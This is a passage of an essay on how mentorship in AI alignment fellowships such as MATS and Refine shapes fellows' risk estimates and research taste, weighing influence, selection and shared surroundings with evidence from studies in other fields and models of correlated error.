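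### Evidence that only insiders see

In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

This is much the same reason Conjecture gave in 2022, and it may be a good one. But a company would also have commercial reasons to keep such evidence from competitors, and an outsider can't tell how much each reason contributed. Readers therefore can't check METR's conclusions against the evidence that mattered most.

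An Anthropic mentor who has seen internal evidence of this kind might tell a fellow to drop a two-year project because AI will overtake it, without being able to explain why they believe that. The advice could be excellent, but the fellow couldn't distinguish it from the advice of a mentor who had no special evidence and had just picked up their colleagues' outlook. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* describes a related difficulty in biosecurity, where people struggle to compare biological risks with risks from AI because even discussing a concrete threat model could spread dangerous information.

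A fellowship could give mentees some check on such advice by asking a researcher from another group to hear the mentor's reasons in confidence and say whether they seem sound. The mentee would still be deferring, but to two people who might have disagreed rather than to the mentor alone.

Mentors could also keep a dated record of what they hold back, noting what harm they expect from publication, how soon they expect it, and when they think someone else will make the same discovery. Other groups often do so independently. If one of them publishes and no harm follows within the period the mentor named, that is some evidence that the mentor was too cautious. If a company quickly uses the discovery to train a stronger model, the mentor was probably right to wait. Either way, the mentor could show the record to the mentee, who would learn more from it than from being told to keep quiet.

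## Influence, selection or shared surroundings

A mentor and a mentee might also agree because they share the same surroundings. If both think a certain result is too dangerous to post, they may have picked up their caution from the forums they read and the people they have lunch with, and would have agreed even if they had never met. Influence, selection and shared surroundings probably all contribute to the agreement between any real pair.

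A fellowship that wants its fellows' views to vary more needs to know whether influence, selection or shared surroundings has the largest effect. If mentors have a strong influence, it should recruit different mentors. If mentors mostly pick people who agree with them, changing the admissions process would do more. If everyone gets their views from the same few websites, neither change will help much.

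### Telling them apart

Imagine two mentors, one who puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at 60% and one who puts it at 10%, which is well within the range among the field's leaders. Each takes ten fellows, and someone asks all twenty for their own estimates in the first week and again in the last. Depending on what is at work, the average answers might look like this:

| What is at work | Pessimist's fellows | Optimist's fellows |
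|---|---|---|
| Influence only | 30% → 40% | 30% → 24% |
| Selection only | 45% → 45% | 18% → 18% |
| Surroundings only | 30% → 38% | 30% → 38% |
| All three | 40% → 51% | 24% → 27% |

Someone who met the fellows only in the last week would find the largest gap, 27 points, in the case where nobody had changed their mind. If shared surroundings cause all the change, the pessimist sees ten fellows become more worried and may well attribute this to their own mentoring. The pessimist has no particular reason to check the optimist's fellows, who became just as worried.

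In the last row, selection accounts for the 16-point gap in the first week. The mentors then widen the gap by 8 points. The average across both groups also rises by 7 points, probably because of something all the fellows experienced, unless the pessimistic mentor is more persuasive than the other.

This arithmetic can still mislead. Someone may apply to a pessimist because they have recently started to worry, and their worry would have kept growing under any mentor, but the change would look like influence. The ten fellows in a stream also talk to each other, so the mentor may have persuaded only one of them, who persuaded the rest. And a mentee may reach the mentor's number for different reasons, as Turner's objection to shared practices would suggest.

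### How mentors and employers choose

An interviewer working for MATS asked seven current and former mentors which of their fellows had impressed them in the summer and autumn of 2022, and what the others lacked. The mentors praised people who stayed energetic without a clear direction, and who emailed someone or asked another fellow when they got stuck. Some valued a good feel for language models, and some wished fellows could describe their main obstacle more briefly. They also wanted "strong and concrete models of AI safety".

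Only the last of these comes close to an outlook on risk, since a model of AI safety normally includes a threat model. A mentor could easily favour applicants who share his model without meaning to. Suppose Daniel's mentor interviews two applicants. One explains in five steps how a system could learn to hide its goals, and the other explains in five steps why ordinary testing would catch it. The mentor knows the first argument so well that he fills in its gaps without noticing, but he stops the second applicant at every gap. He then sincerely reports that the first applicant had the stronger model. The interviews don't record whether the models that impressed real mentors resembled their own.

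The mentors gave different accounts of where such models come from. One thought the best way to get them was working closely with a mentor who already had them. Others emphasised spending a long time thinking about the problem alone. One had read everything on Paul Christiano's alignment blog and found it very valuable. A fellow's strong model could therefore be a reason the mentor picked them, a result of the mentoring, or a result of reading online.

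Mentors who preferred people who agreed with them might not say so. One reader of the interviews suspected that mentors had avoided saying their best fellows were simply cleverer because it is uncomfortable to say, though the interviewer had listened for polite versions of this and rarely heard any. Saying that the best fellows were the ones who agreed with them would be at least as uncomfortable, and mentors might not realize it was true.

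Selection continues after the fellowship. In the 23 interviews that Teichman conducted for MATS Research, the main hiring signal was having worked with the candidate directly, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. Organisations found this more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. They are wary of hiring the wrong person because supervisors are so scarce. Ordinary academic references counted for little ("every professor says their students are brilliant"), but employers gave a lot of weight to evaluations from safety researchers they knew.

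One suggestion was that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would probably help employers, but a mark for taste can partly reflect how much the fellow agrees with the mentor. In Baig and colleagues' study, experienced researchers barely agreed about ordinary pairs of proposals, so an honest mentor could give a low mark to a fellow whose taste is good but different from their own.

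The large AI companies may also consider outside candidates for safety research who have specific expertise or "strong mission alignment". Someone who thought the risk was negligible might struggle to demonstrate such alignment, though it doesn't require any particular p(doom). Smaller groups often rely on personal connections. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for his team, told Transformer that it was much easier to deal with someone he already knew than with a random person from the internet. This saves time, but the people he already knows have probably read much of what he has.

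Mild preferences compound over several such stages. Suppose a newcomer must pass three stages: admission, a fellowship extension and a job application. At each stage, someone who shares the senior researchers' outlook has a 60% chance of passing, and someone who doesn't has a 40% chance. If the applicants are evenly split at the start, 77% of those who pass all three stages will share the outlook (0.6³ ÷ (0.6³ + 0.4³)), although nobody has changed their mind.

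Employers face a similar problem in telling influence from selection. Some told MATS Research that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. If a prospective employer can't tell after three months whether a fellow's judgement is their own, a survey of fellows' opinions in their final week is unlikely to show it.

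### The same forums, funders and offices

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues study the intellectual world that mentors and mentees share. According to a summary by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, they argue that several overlapping communities have merged into one. These communities are interested in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time) and longtermism (the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions). The merged community develops its ideas on forums and through forecasts, research and prizes.

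People can take part in most of this without a mentor. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI) and follows the debates online. The student takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the forums in their spare time. If that student later applied for a fellowship, they might share many views with a mentor they had never met. They would know the same widely quoted forecasts, and could see from the prizes on offer which questions funders thought worth paying for.

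A small circle of like-minded donors pays for much of the field's training, including MATS. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025, according to Transformer. Nearly all safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have close friends, colleagues or partners elsewhere in the field, so a mentor and mentee there could pick up the same opinion from people they both know.

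Surroundings might explain why so many people took up interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, an interpretability mentor and their fellow may share a taste in problems because both responded to the same employer and funders. Students can also influence what their advisers study. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that students' need for advisers and funders' need for grant recipients had pushed some academics who study language processing into interpretability.

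Ahmed and colleagues describe where ideas circulate but don't measure how far those ideas changed anyone. Surroundings are hard to separate from influence, because mentors write many of the posts that circulate. Someone who reads a researcher's blog for two years and then applies to work with them arrives already agreeing. A first-week survey would count that agreement as selection, even though the mentor caused it.

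### Choosing an adviser for other reasons

Researchers in other fields have made more progress in separating influence, selection and shared surroundings. *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching* (Liu, Stuart and Azoulay, 2017) used records of academic biomedical scientists' training and later work to test whether young scientists became more likely to patent their work if their advisers had done so.

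Liu and colleagues' method relies on what they call "partially deliberate" matching, in which people choose each other for a few reasons and get the rest of the person as well. Someone might choose a flatmate because the rent suits them and they both like quiet, and only later discover that the flatmate is vegetarian. If the person who chose is eating less meat a year later, selection is an unlikely explanation, because diet played no part in the choice.

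Similarly, a young scientist might choose an adviser for the research, without considering the adviser's attitude to patents, and then pick up that attitude. The argument would be weaker if many scientists had chosen advisers for the advisers' commercial interests. Liu and colleagues used qualitative methods as well as statistics to support their view that the advisers were the cause.

Liu and colleagues found that young scientists adopted their advisers' orientation towards commercial science, and that patenting passed from adviser to advisee. A simple comparison of advisees could exaggerate this effect, because scientists may choose their advisers by subject. An adviser and advisee who both work on antibodies, for example, may both file patents because antibodies can become drugs. To address this, they used *inverse probability weighting*. They estimated how likely each scientist was to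 have a patenting adviser, given their recorded characteristics, then gave more weight to scientists whose type of adviser was unusual for someone like them.

To see what this does, take 200 hypothetical scientists in two fields:

| | Patenting adviser | Other adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Field with many patents | 40 of 80 patent (50%) | 8 of 20 patent (40%) |
| Field with few patents | 4 of 20 patent (20%) | 8 of 80 patent (10%) |
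| Both fields | 44 of 100 patent | 16 of 100 patent |

Overall, the share of scientists who patent is 28 points higher among those with patenting advisers, but within each field the difference is only 10. In the field with few patents, a scientist had a 20% chance of getting a patenting adviser, so each of the 20 who did counts five times (1 ÷ 0.2). In the other field the chance was 80%, so each of the 80 who did counts 1.25 times (1 ÷ 0.8). This gives the two fields equal weight among advisees of patenting advisers, and the weighted share who patent is 35%. The same procedure gives 25% for the other scientists, so the difference falls to 10 points. The other 18 points came from scientists and advisers sharing a field.

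In the real data, the advisers' estimated influence remained after weighting. But weighting only corrects for things researchers have recorded. If scientists with an unrecorded taste for business had tended to choose patenting advisers, the estimate would still be too high.

Liu and colleagues therefore also used *instrumental variables*. An instrument is something that affects which adviser a person gets but can't affect their later patenting in any other way. A possible example is a vacancy that happens to open in a patenting adviser's laboratory the month someone finishes their doctorate. The timing has nothing to do with how business-minded the person is, so if people who get such vacancies go on to patent more, the adviser is probably the reason. Nobody can fully test whether an instrument affects patenting only through the adviser, but this method also pointed to influence. The qualitative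 evidence, the weighting and the instruments have different weaknesses, which makes their agreement fairly persuasive.

It is harder to say how much of the influence came from the adviser personally, because a postdoc in a laboratory that files patents may also meet patent lawyers and have colleagues who have started companies.

### Supervisors who share their data

Haven, Abunijela and colleagues (2023), in *Biomedical supervisors’ role modeling of open science practices*, studied habits closer to those an alignment mentor might pass on. They matched 211 doctoral candidates with their main supervisors at four Dutch university medical centres. They examined 2,062 papers to see whether candidates were more likely to share their data, or to make their papers free to read, if their supervisors did so.

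Candidates whose supervisors had shared data at least once had 2.2 times the odds of sharing the data behind a paper, compared with candidates whose supervisors had not. That estimate relied on software to find statements about open data, and a check by hand found that only 100 of the 179 papers it flagged actually had open data. Removing the false positives raised the odds ratio to 4.6. At that ratio, if 3% of papers by candidates with non-sharing supervisors had open data, about 12% of papers by candidates with data-sharing supervisors would. The estimate is imprecise (its 95% interval runs from 1.9 to 11.4), partly because only 34 of the candidates' papers had verified open data.

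For open access, surroundings explain more. Candidates whose supervisors published openly more often than the national average had twice the odds of doing so themselves. After Haven and colleagues controlled for which medical centre the pair belonged to, the odds ratio fell to 1.64 (plausible range 0.94 to 2.85) and was no longer statistically significant. Supervisors may still have some effect, but Dutch universities have deals with publishers, and the national research council requires open access for work it funds. About 83% of the papers were open, so a supervisor and a candidate would often both have published openly even if they had never discussed it.

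A shared habit is better evidence of influence when few people around the pair have it. Only about 5% of the papers had verified open data, and controlling for the medical centre didn't weaken the link between supervisors and candidates. The same should apply in alignment. If a fellow and a mentor at an AI company both use the company's standard evaluation tools, that is weak evidence that the mentor influenced the fellow. It would be stronger evidence if they both reran every experiment five times and nobody else in the building did.

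The link between supervisors' and candidates' data sharing could still come from their field. Geneticists can usually share data more easily than clinical researchers, who have to protect patients' privacy, and the analysis didn't adjust for this. In biomedicine, a supervisor is also normally a co-author of the candidate's thesis papers, and may have been the one who posted the data. Haven and colleagues examined only papers from the thesis, so they couldn't see whether candidates kept sharing data after they left. They don't claim to have shown causation, and they point out that influence may run in both directions, since doctoral candidates lead many of the campaigns for open science.

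### Random assignment

If neither the mentor nor the student chooses the other, selection can't explain why they agree. Eesley and Wang (2017), in *Social influence in career choice*, studied an entrepreneurship class that randomly assigned students to mentors, only some of whom were entrepreneurs. Students mentored by entrepreneurs were more likely to go on to entrepreneurial careers. The effect was strongest among students whose parents weren't entrepreneurs, much as the Harvard talk on AI risk had the most effect on people who had heard little about the subject. Eesley and Wang found that mentors influenced whether students joined a young company, but not whether they founded one.

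Innovation Growth Lab describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. The class was a ten-week elective at an engineering school in a technology hub, for carefully selected undergraduates who were already interested in entrepreneurship. Each team had two mentors, who were supposed to spend 5 to 10 hours with the students over the ten weeks. The entrepreneur mentors and the other mentors had similar backgrounds, apart from their experience of starting companies. Students with two entrepreneur mentors changed more than students with one.

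That is less contact than the minimum of 12 hours a MATS fellow can expect. The students had also chosen the subject and had plenty of other exposure to start-ups, yet a mentor evidently still made a difference to them. This is the best reason to expect that alignment mentors have some real influence on their fellows too.

But the organisers also asked mentors to open up their networks to the students, and an entrepreneur presumably knows more people who are hiring for start-ups. Some students may have changed careers because they got an introduction, without judging the risks or rewards any differently. That would fit the difference between joining and founding, since an introduction helps more with getting a job at a young company than with starting one. Similarly, a fellow who follows a mentor into an AI company may just have been looking for a job, so that choice is not a good measure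 of the fellow's outlook.

### Training or weeding out

Opinions are harder to study than careers, but one experiment comes close to testing whether people absorb the outlook of their field. In *Manufacturing 'Economics' Minds*, Javdani and Chang (2025) asked 2,735 economics students in 10 countries how far they agreed with 15 statements on economic topics. All the students read the same statements, but they were randomly assigned to see them attributed to a mainstream economist, to someone less mainstream, or to no one.

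When an argument carried a non-mainstream name instead of a mainstream one, students' agreement fell by 0.185 points on a five-point scale, or 16% of a standard deviation. Removing the name lowered agreement by 0.40 points, or 35% of a standard deviation. Yet 67% of the students said they judged arguments by their content alone.

One of the statements came from the economist Dani Rodrik, who thinks the profession's social pressures push economists to think alike. Three-quarters of the students agreed with it, but agreed less when the survey attributed it to Anwar Shaikh, an economist outside the mainstream.

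Javdani and Chang attribute the results to bias in favour of the mainstream and of authority. Authority seems to matter at least as much, because statements with a less mainstream name still did better than statements with no name. But giving weight to a known author isn't always a bias, since a student who can't check a claim about trade has some reason to trust it more if a trade specialist made it.

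Doctoral students reacted most to the switch to a less mainstream name, which reduced their agreement by 23% of a standard deviation, compared with about 9% for undergraduates and master's students. They were also the most likely to say they judged arguments by content alone (76.5%, against 55.3% of undergraduates).

The experiment can't show whether years of training made the doctoral students more deferential. Javdani and Chang randomised the names, so they know that the names affected the answers. But they couldn't randomise who took a doctorate, and they surveyed each student only once. As they acknowledge, students who don't "think like an economist" may be less likely to start a doctorate or more likely to leave.

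Selection alone could produce the whole difference. Suppose some students react to names by 30% of a standard deviation, others don't react at all, and nobody ever changes. If 30% of undergraduates react, the undergraduate average will be 9% of a standard deviation. If 77% of those who go on to a doctorate react, the doctoral average will be 23%. Doctoral students may also react more because they know more about the economists named, although the survey gave everyone a few details about each. Measuring the effect of training would require testing students before they start a doctorate and again several years later, including those who dropped out.

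Comparisons between junior and senior alignment researchers have the same weakness. If the seniors were more pessimistic than new fellows, experience might have made them so, or the optimists might have left for better-paid work.

### Whether the methods carry over

Liu and colleagues' approach works only if the trait being studied had little to do with why two people chose each other. Risk outlook in alignment research probably doesn't meet this condition. Applicants can read what many mentors think before they rank the streams. Someone who considers deceptive AI a fantasy is unlikely to rank a stream on it first, and a mentor is unlikely to rank that person highly. If asked why they had wanted their mentor, some MATS alumni would surely mention a shared view of the problem. MATS mentors also score fellows on "mission alignment", so outlook affects their final evaluations of fellows as well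 as whom they select.

The method could work better for other things mentors pass on. Few applicants seem likely to choose a mentor for how often the mentor repeats an experiment or how long they hold back a draft. A researcher could study these habits roughly as Liu and colleagues studied patenting, after checking application forms to confirm that hardly anyone mentions them. The researcher would need to compare mentors who do similar research. Theorists and experimenters have different standards of evidence because of their subjects, so comparing them would repeat the problem with antibodies.

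To study outlook, a fellowship would have to assign fellows to mentors at random. It could avoid unsuitable placements by tossing a coin only when two mentors both want the same two fellows and both fellows would be happy in either stream. But this might take a lot of fellows. Suppose the changes in individual fellows' risk estimates over a fellowship have a standard deviation of 12 points, and having a pessimist instead of an optimist as a mentor makes an average difference of 5 points. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, the fellowship would need about 90 fellows in each group. The largest MATS cohort had 120 places in total, and only some of those fellows would be willing to work with either mentor.

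Those flexible fellows may also be easier to influence than people who insist on one mentor. *Should Human Capital Development Programs be Mandatory or Voluntary?* reports an experiment with newly hired workers that could separate the effect of having a mentor from differences between people who do and don't want one. The researchers first randomised whole training classes. In some classes the firm assigned mentors without asking who wanted one, and in others it first asked each new worker privately whether they were interested in the programme. Within the classes, they also randomised which workers got a mentor.

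A fellowship can hardly leave half its fellows without a mentor, but it could randomise which mentor they get. It could ask all fellows privately which mentors they prefer, then follow those preferences in some cohorts and assign mentors at random in others. In the cohorts that followed preferences, the gap in outlook between streams in week one would show how strongly people sort themselves by outlook. In the randomised cohorts, any gap that emerged by the last week would come from the mentors and their streams. The fellowship would need several cohorts of each kind, because a striking new AI model released midway through one could change everyone's estimates at once.

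Fellows might reasonably object to being randomly assigned a mentor for twelve weeks, and some projects would suffer. Asking fellows for risk estimates before their first meeting with the mentor would take very little effort. If a pessimistic mentor's fellows already averaged 45% on the first morning, the meetings could not have caused that estimate, though reading the mentor's blog might have influenced it.

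## Shared errors and the defence of independent judgement

Mentors may persuade their mentees or choose people who already agree with them. Either way, the field ends up with many people who are likely to make the same mistakes and can't easily catch them by comparing their views.

### How many opinions a field has

Suppose *n* equally reliable people estimate the same quantity, and the average correlation between their errors is *r*. Averaging their answers removes as much random error as averaging this many fully independent answers:

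*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula gives *n* when everyone errs independently (*r* = 0) and 1 when everyone makes the same error (*r* = 1). This is because if one person's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent answers has variance *v*/*n*. Correlation raises this to *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, which a smaller group of independent people could match.

The February 2026 survey of the field's leaders had 59 answers. With *r* = 0.1, these are worth about 8.7 independent opinions, and with *r* = 0.3 about 3.2. Both values are assumptions, since nobody has measured *r* for risk estimates in alignment. Measuring it would require knowing how wrong each answer was. The wide spread of the answers doesn't show that *r* is low. If one flawed article had raised everyone's estimate by about ten points, the estimates would still differ about as much as before.

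Recruiting more people hardly helps if they all learn from the same sources. With *r* at 0.3, doubling the group to 118 would raise the effective number only from 3.21 to 3.27. Reducing *r* to 0.2 among the original 59 would raise it to 4.7.

A field also needs somebody to try the right approach. In Nanda's toy example, ten researchers hold ten different views. If exactly one of them is right, and ten newcomers each pick a researcher at random and adopt that person's agenda, there is a 65% chance that at least one works on the right one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If all ten adopt the most famous researcher's agenda, and that researcher is no likelier than the others to be right, the chance is 10%. The newcomers defer completely in both cases, but deferring to the same person does the field much more harm.

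### Why work on decision theory?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a theorist who spent about ten years on alignment, thinks he took part in a shared error of this kind. In 2016 he was working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. If asked why, he would have explained how a better understanding of agents might eventually let people set an AI's values. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), he wishes he would instead have answered, "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that and it seems interesting". The longer explanation was also true, but it obscured why he had chosen the topic.

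He thinks many people deferred to Yudkowsky in this way, and so the field put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build superhuman AI. People who still consider technical research the most promising approach wouldn't call this an error. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, agreed that people had deferred too much but disputed the explanation. He said he had pointed out several of Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes at the time, and that people planning a career in the field could have studied strategic questions for themselves. In his view, Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to these questions, and people wrongly trusted him to choose the strategy too.

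Benson-Tilsen had set out the general case in *Dangers of deference* (2022). People who adopt someone else's conclusion don't get the details behind it, so they don't know which new evidence should change it. If they expect to defer anyway, they have less reason to look for evidence. They may also copy beliefs the other person never held. For example, if a mentor publicly praises a company's safety plan to stay on good terms with the company, the mentees may come to believe the praise. These problems get worse when people choose whom to trust by how many others already trust that person. Benson-Tilsen argues from experience and doesn't measure how often any of this happens.

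### Zollman's model

In 2007, the philosopher Kevin Zollman published a model, adapted from economics, of how mistakes spread among scientists who don't defer at all. The scientists choose between an established method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each starts with a random degree of confidence in the new method. In every round, they use whichever method they think is better, see their own results and those of their neighbours in the network, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. If everybody gives up on the new method, the group gets no more evidence about it and keeps using the established one, even if the new one is better.

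Suppose the established method works 50% of the time and the new one works either 60% or 40% of the time. In fact, the new one works 60% of the time. Three scientists, Ann, Bea and Carl, each start out 60% confident that the new method is better and try it ten times. Ann has bad luck and gets three successes, Bea gets five and Carl gets six. Each success multiplies a scientist's odds in favour of the new method by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), and each failure divides them by 1.5.

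If all three see all the results, they count 14 successes and 16 failures. Their confidence falls to 40%, they all return to the established method, and they never find out that they were wrong. Now suppose Ann and Carl each share results only with Bea. Ann's confidence falls to 23% and Bea's to 40%, so both give up the new method. But Carl has seen only Bea's results and his own, and his confidence rises to 77%, so he carries on. If he gets six successes in the next round, which is the average for the new method, Bea's confidence returns to 60% and she starts using it again. Ann will then see Bea's new results.

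Zollman's simulations showed the same pattern. Scientists in a ring, each seeing only two neighbours' results, settled on the better method more often than scientists who saw everyone's results, but they took longer. In a later paper he compared this with research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren correctly revived the idea in the 1980s. The later paper also found that very firm starting opinions can protect a group from early mistakes, but a group with both firm opinions and few connections may take far too long to agree.

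Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied in 2017 that sparse networks help only in a narrow range of conditions. They ran the model with many more combinations of settings and found that sparse networks did noticeably better only when learning was hard, with few scientists, few trials per round and little difference between the methods. In easier cases, almost any network found the better method, and well-connected ones found it sooner.

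Alignment research might fall within that range, because many of its research groups are small and their results are noisy. But nobody has estimated the relevant numbers, and a slow decision could be harmful if powerful AI arrives soon. The model fits a question such as whether sparse autoencoders are useful much better than it fits the probability of catastrophe, for which there are no trial results. The scientists in Zollman's model also share their data. Mentees who accept a verdict without seeing the data are even less likely to notice that it rests on one unlucky experiment.

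### The case for inheriting judgement

A newcomer has to rely on other people for nearly everything. Benson-Tilsen accepts this, and says that people can become experts on almost any small set of questions but not on most of the questions they care about. Suppose a fellow's project depends on ten background assumptions about matters such as how training shapes a model's goals or whether a certain kind of test can be trusted. If each one took three months to investigate properly, the fellow would need two and a half years before starting a twelve-week project.

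Newcomers who ignore their mentors wouldn't necessarily make independent mistakes either. Ten people without mentors may all forget to run a baseline, or all invent the same plan for controlling AI and overlook the same flaw. A mentor who has seen the flaw before can save them months. Removing an error they share can also make their remaining errors less alike.

Shared taste also helps a group finish long projects. A team might need three years to build a set of realistic tests for deception. If there is a 5% chance each month that someone persuades the others to switch to a more exciting idea, the team has only a 16% chance of finishing (0.95³⁶). At 1% a month, the chance of finishing is 70%. The Glasgow physicists who trusted Checkhov kept working through months of failure for a similar reason. But a team that agrees this firmly will also finish projects it should have abandoned.

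One commenter on *Dangers of deference* thought that relying on others makes people massively more efficient and probably more accurate, as long as they rely on mainstream thinkers and not contrarians. That advice is harder to apply in alignment, where mainstream AI researchers and the field's own leaders give very different risk estimates. Another commenter proposed a compromise in which people who want to do original research trust others about what is worth investigating, but not about the conclusions. A mentee could take a mentor's word that a question deserves a month of work and still report an answer the mentor didn't expect.

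Even someone who gives experts' opinions their proper weight can undervalue unusual plans. A commenter on *Ingroup deference* imagines a person who thinks a new plan has a 90% chance of working and would earn $1,000, while experts give it a 10% chance and think it would earn $100. Someone who trusts both views equally might average the probabilities to 50% and the payoffs to $550, and value the plan at $275. But the plan is worth $900 if the person is right and $10 if the experts are right, so its expected value is $455. Averaging the probabilities and payoffs separately ignores the fact that the plan is most likely to succeed in the case where success would be worth most. A fellow who follows the consensus whenever it seems more likely to be right could make a similar mistake when choosing a project.

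### Refine

In 2022 the company Conjecture ran Refine, an incubator for people who would develop their own alignment research agendas, radically different from the existing ones. Conjecture argued that alignment was hard enough to need much more varied approaches. MATS matches each fellow with a mentor, but Refine's participants had no assigned mentors and instead got feedback on their own ideas.

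Adam Shimi, who ran Refine, reported in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) that it had scored 0 out of 5 by its original target. Of the five participants, two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

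Shimi blamed this partly on recruitment. Conjecture had advertised on effective altruism and rationalist websites, Slack groups and Discord servers, so it drew people who were alike in many ways and would not find linguists or sociologists. He also thought that most participants had the traits needed for independent research but each was weak in at least one, such as generating ideas or coping with the strain of working alone. The programme spent much of its time discussing two of Conjecture's own ideas. In hindsight, he would have started with a tour of existing research and had participants look for as many flaws as possible in current models of the problem. He concluded that people who want to depart from the field's ideas should first learn them well.

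Despite the score, all five participants said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. They published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and several established researchers told Shimi that participants had gained a deep understanding of the problem.

Five people are too few to show that this kind of programme can't work. If each had a 10% chance of producing a radically new agenda, there would still be a 59% chance that none of them did (0.9⁵). Refine also had no comparison group. But it was unusual in setting a clear target for originality and reporting that it missed.

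Shimi decided not to run a second cohort. He had come to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because it leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to the next generation. He preferred to work on that question himself, and thought MATS and similar programmes were better at training people. He shared some of his ideas with MATS, including the value of productive mistakes in science, which he thought would slightly counter its emphasis on mentoring. AFFINE, a retreat where participants mostly tutor one another, is a later attempt to help people find their own ways of framing the problem. Its organisers published a narrative account of the first seminar, but the account does not test whether the method works.

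### Pretending to have an inside view

Judgements in a field may look more independent than they are because people are embarrassed to admit that they are deferring. John Wentworth discusses the wider problem in *Inside Views, Impostor Syndrome, and the Great LARP* (2023). (LARP is live-action role-playing, or acting out a character.) He thinks most people who feel like impostors are right, because they, like most of their colleagues, don't have a model of how their field works. His counterexample is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who can look at a proposal and say which known obstacle it would have to overcome.

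Wentworth thinks even a wrong model is useful. Someone in a dark room who suspects there is a wall can check for it and avoid it, while someone who doesn't suspect it keeps bumping into it in different places. He thinks the worst result of pretending is that people don't get the time to build models. He advises them to say openly that they are still learning, to find out exactly why an experiment failed, and to work backwards now and then from a large goal. He expects that after a few years of this they will probably have some models of their own.

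In 2023 MATS described several measures against excessive deference, including a research plan that fellows had to submit after one month in person. The plan had to set out a threat model and explain how the project would reduce the risk. Writing it probably made some fellows notice what they didn't understand. But a fellowship lasts only weeks. A fellow who had no threat model after a month could most easily pass by rewriting the mentor's, and would then appear to have an inside view. This worry is plausible, since one respondent to the 2022 survey on deference later doubted having had the inside view they claimed. MATS could have reduced the temptation to copy by asking fellows to mark which parts they had borrowed.

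Wentworth was writing about fields in general. When a commenter asked what his view of typical machine-learning researchers was based on, he said it was mostly an overall impression from years of dealing with them. Another commenter, who had attended a leading professor's group meetings for about six months, said the professor mainly wanted to know whether a model could be made to do something new, and considered a general theory of neural networks too hard. The commenter still thought the professor exceptionally good at research. Wentworth's account allows for this, since he thinks people can make plenty of progress by trying things if they quickly find out what works.

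### Keeping one's own curiosity

In *Please don't throw your mind away*, Benson-Tilsen describes a typical conversation with a newcomer to the field. The newcomer plans to learn machine learning because other people think it may soon lead to human-level AI. When asked what they have found interesting lately, they mention a video of an octopus swirling its arms and speculate about mating displays and scaring off predators. They love animal behaviour, but have stopped thinking about it to make time for machine learning.

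Benson-Tilsen doesn't tell them to stop learning it, but he worries that people who feel they must justify every thought by its usefulness will lose the habit of what he calls playful thinking, following a question because it interests them. He thinks this habit deepens understanding and gives people practice at finding questions, which they don't get from studying what others recommend. It also makes them less like everyone else, so the field explores more ideas. In terms of the formula, he hopes curiosity lowers *r*.

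A mentor can discourage such thinking by accident. In one of his examples, someone tells a newcomer to leave plenty of time for other interests, but gets excited only when the newcomer talks about preventing AI from destroying the world. The newcomer learns more from the excitement than from the advice.

Several readers who replied to *Please don't throw your mind away* recognised themselves in it. One said their best ideas had come when they felt least obliged to have an impact, because at other times they dropped any idea that didn't look useful within seconds. Another objected that they had learned the inquisitive kind of fun from other people. As a child they enjoyed riding bikes without ever wondering how the gears worked. They became inquisitive in their early teens because Richard Feynman's books and Yudkowsky's essays presented it as what clever people do. If many alignment researchers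 learned to be curious from the same few books and essays, their curiosity may be less independent than it feels.

Benson-Tilsen's later advice has a similar weakness. His *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025) tells newcomers to assume they already defer to others on many important questions, and to gradually doubt the views they have adopted this way. It asks mentors to keep their guidance abstract, as a climbing coach might suggest trying a wider variety of moves rather than say where to put a foot. But it also recommends reading Yudkowsky's less mathematical work on alignment and little else. If every newcomer did this, they would all start from the same author.

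He doesn't claim to have tested any of this. He says he mentored people with "unknown success", and in *Tools for deferring gracefully* he admits he never worked out how to make newcomers see that they were picking up a consensus to defer to. He makes more modest suggestions there. Like Sam Clarke, he wants people to name the source of a borrowed view, and he adds that others should let them do so without embarrassment. A critic can then argue with the source instead of with whoever repeated the claim.

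### Several mentors

Working with more than one mentor should help if the mentors make different mistakes. According to the formula, two mentors whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are worth only 1.1 independent ones, while two with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 1.7. So a fellow would gain more from a few conversations with somebody in a rival group than from a second mentor in the same group. Two mentors who share an outlook may simply pass it on more strongly. In the entrepreneurship class described earlier, students with two entrepreneur mentors changed more than students with one.

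MATS relied on variety among its fellows as well as its mentors. It told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn their mentor's model without having to accept it. It invited seminar speakers who disagreed with each other and mixed research streams in accommodation and discussion groups so that fellows would hear other views. Several fellows switched mentors when their interests diverged. MATS gave no figures on whether any of this made fellows' judgement more independent, and no study appears to have compared alignment mentees who had one mentor with those who had several.

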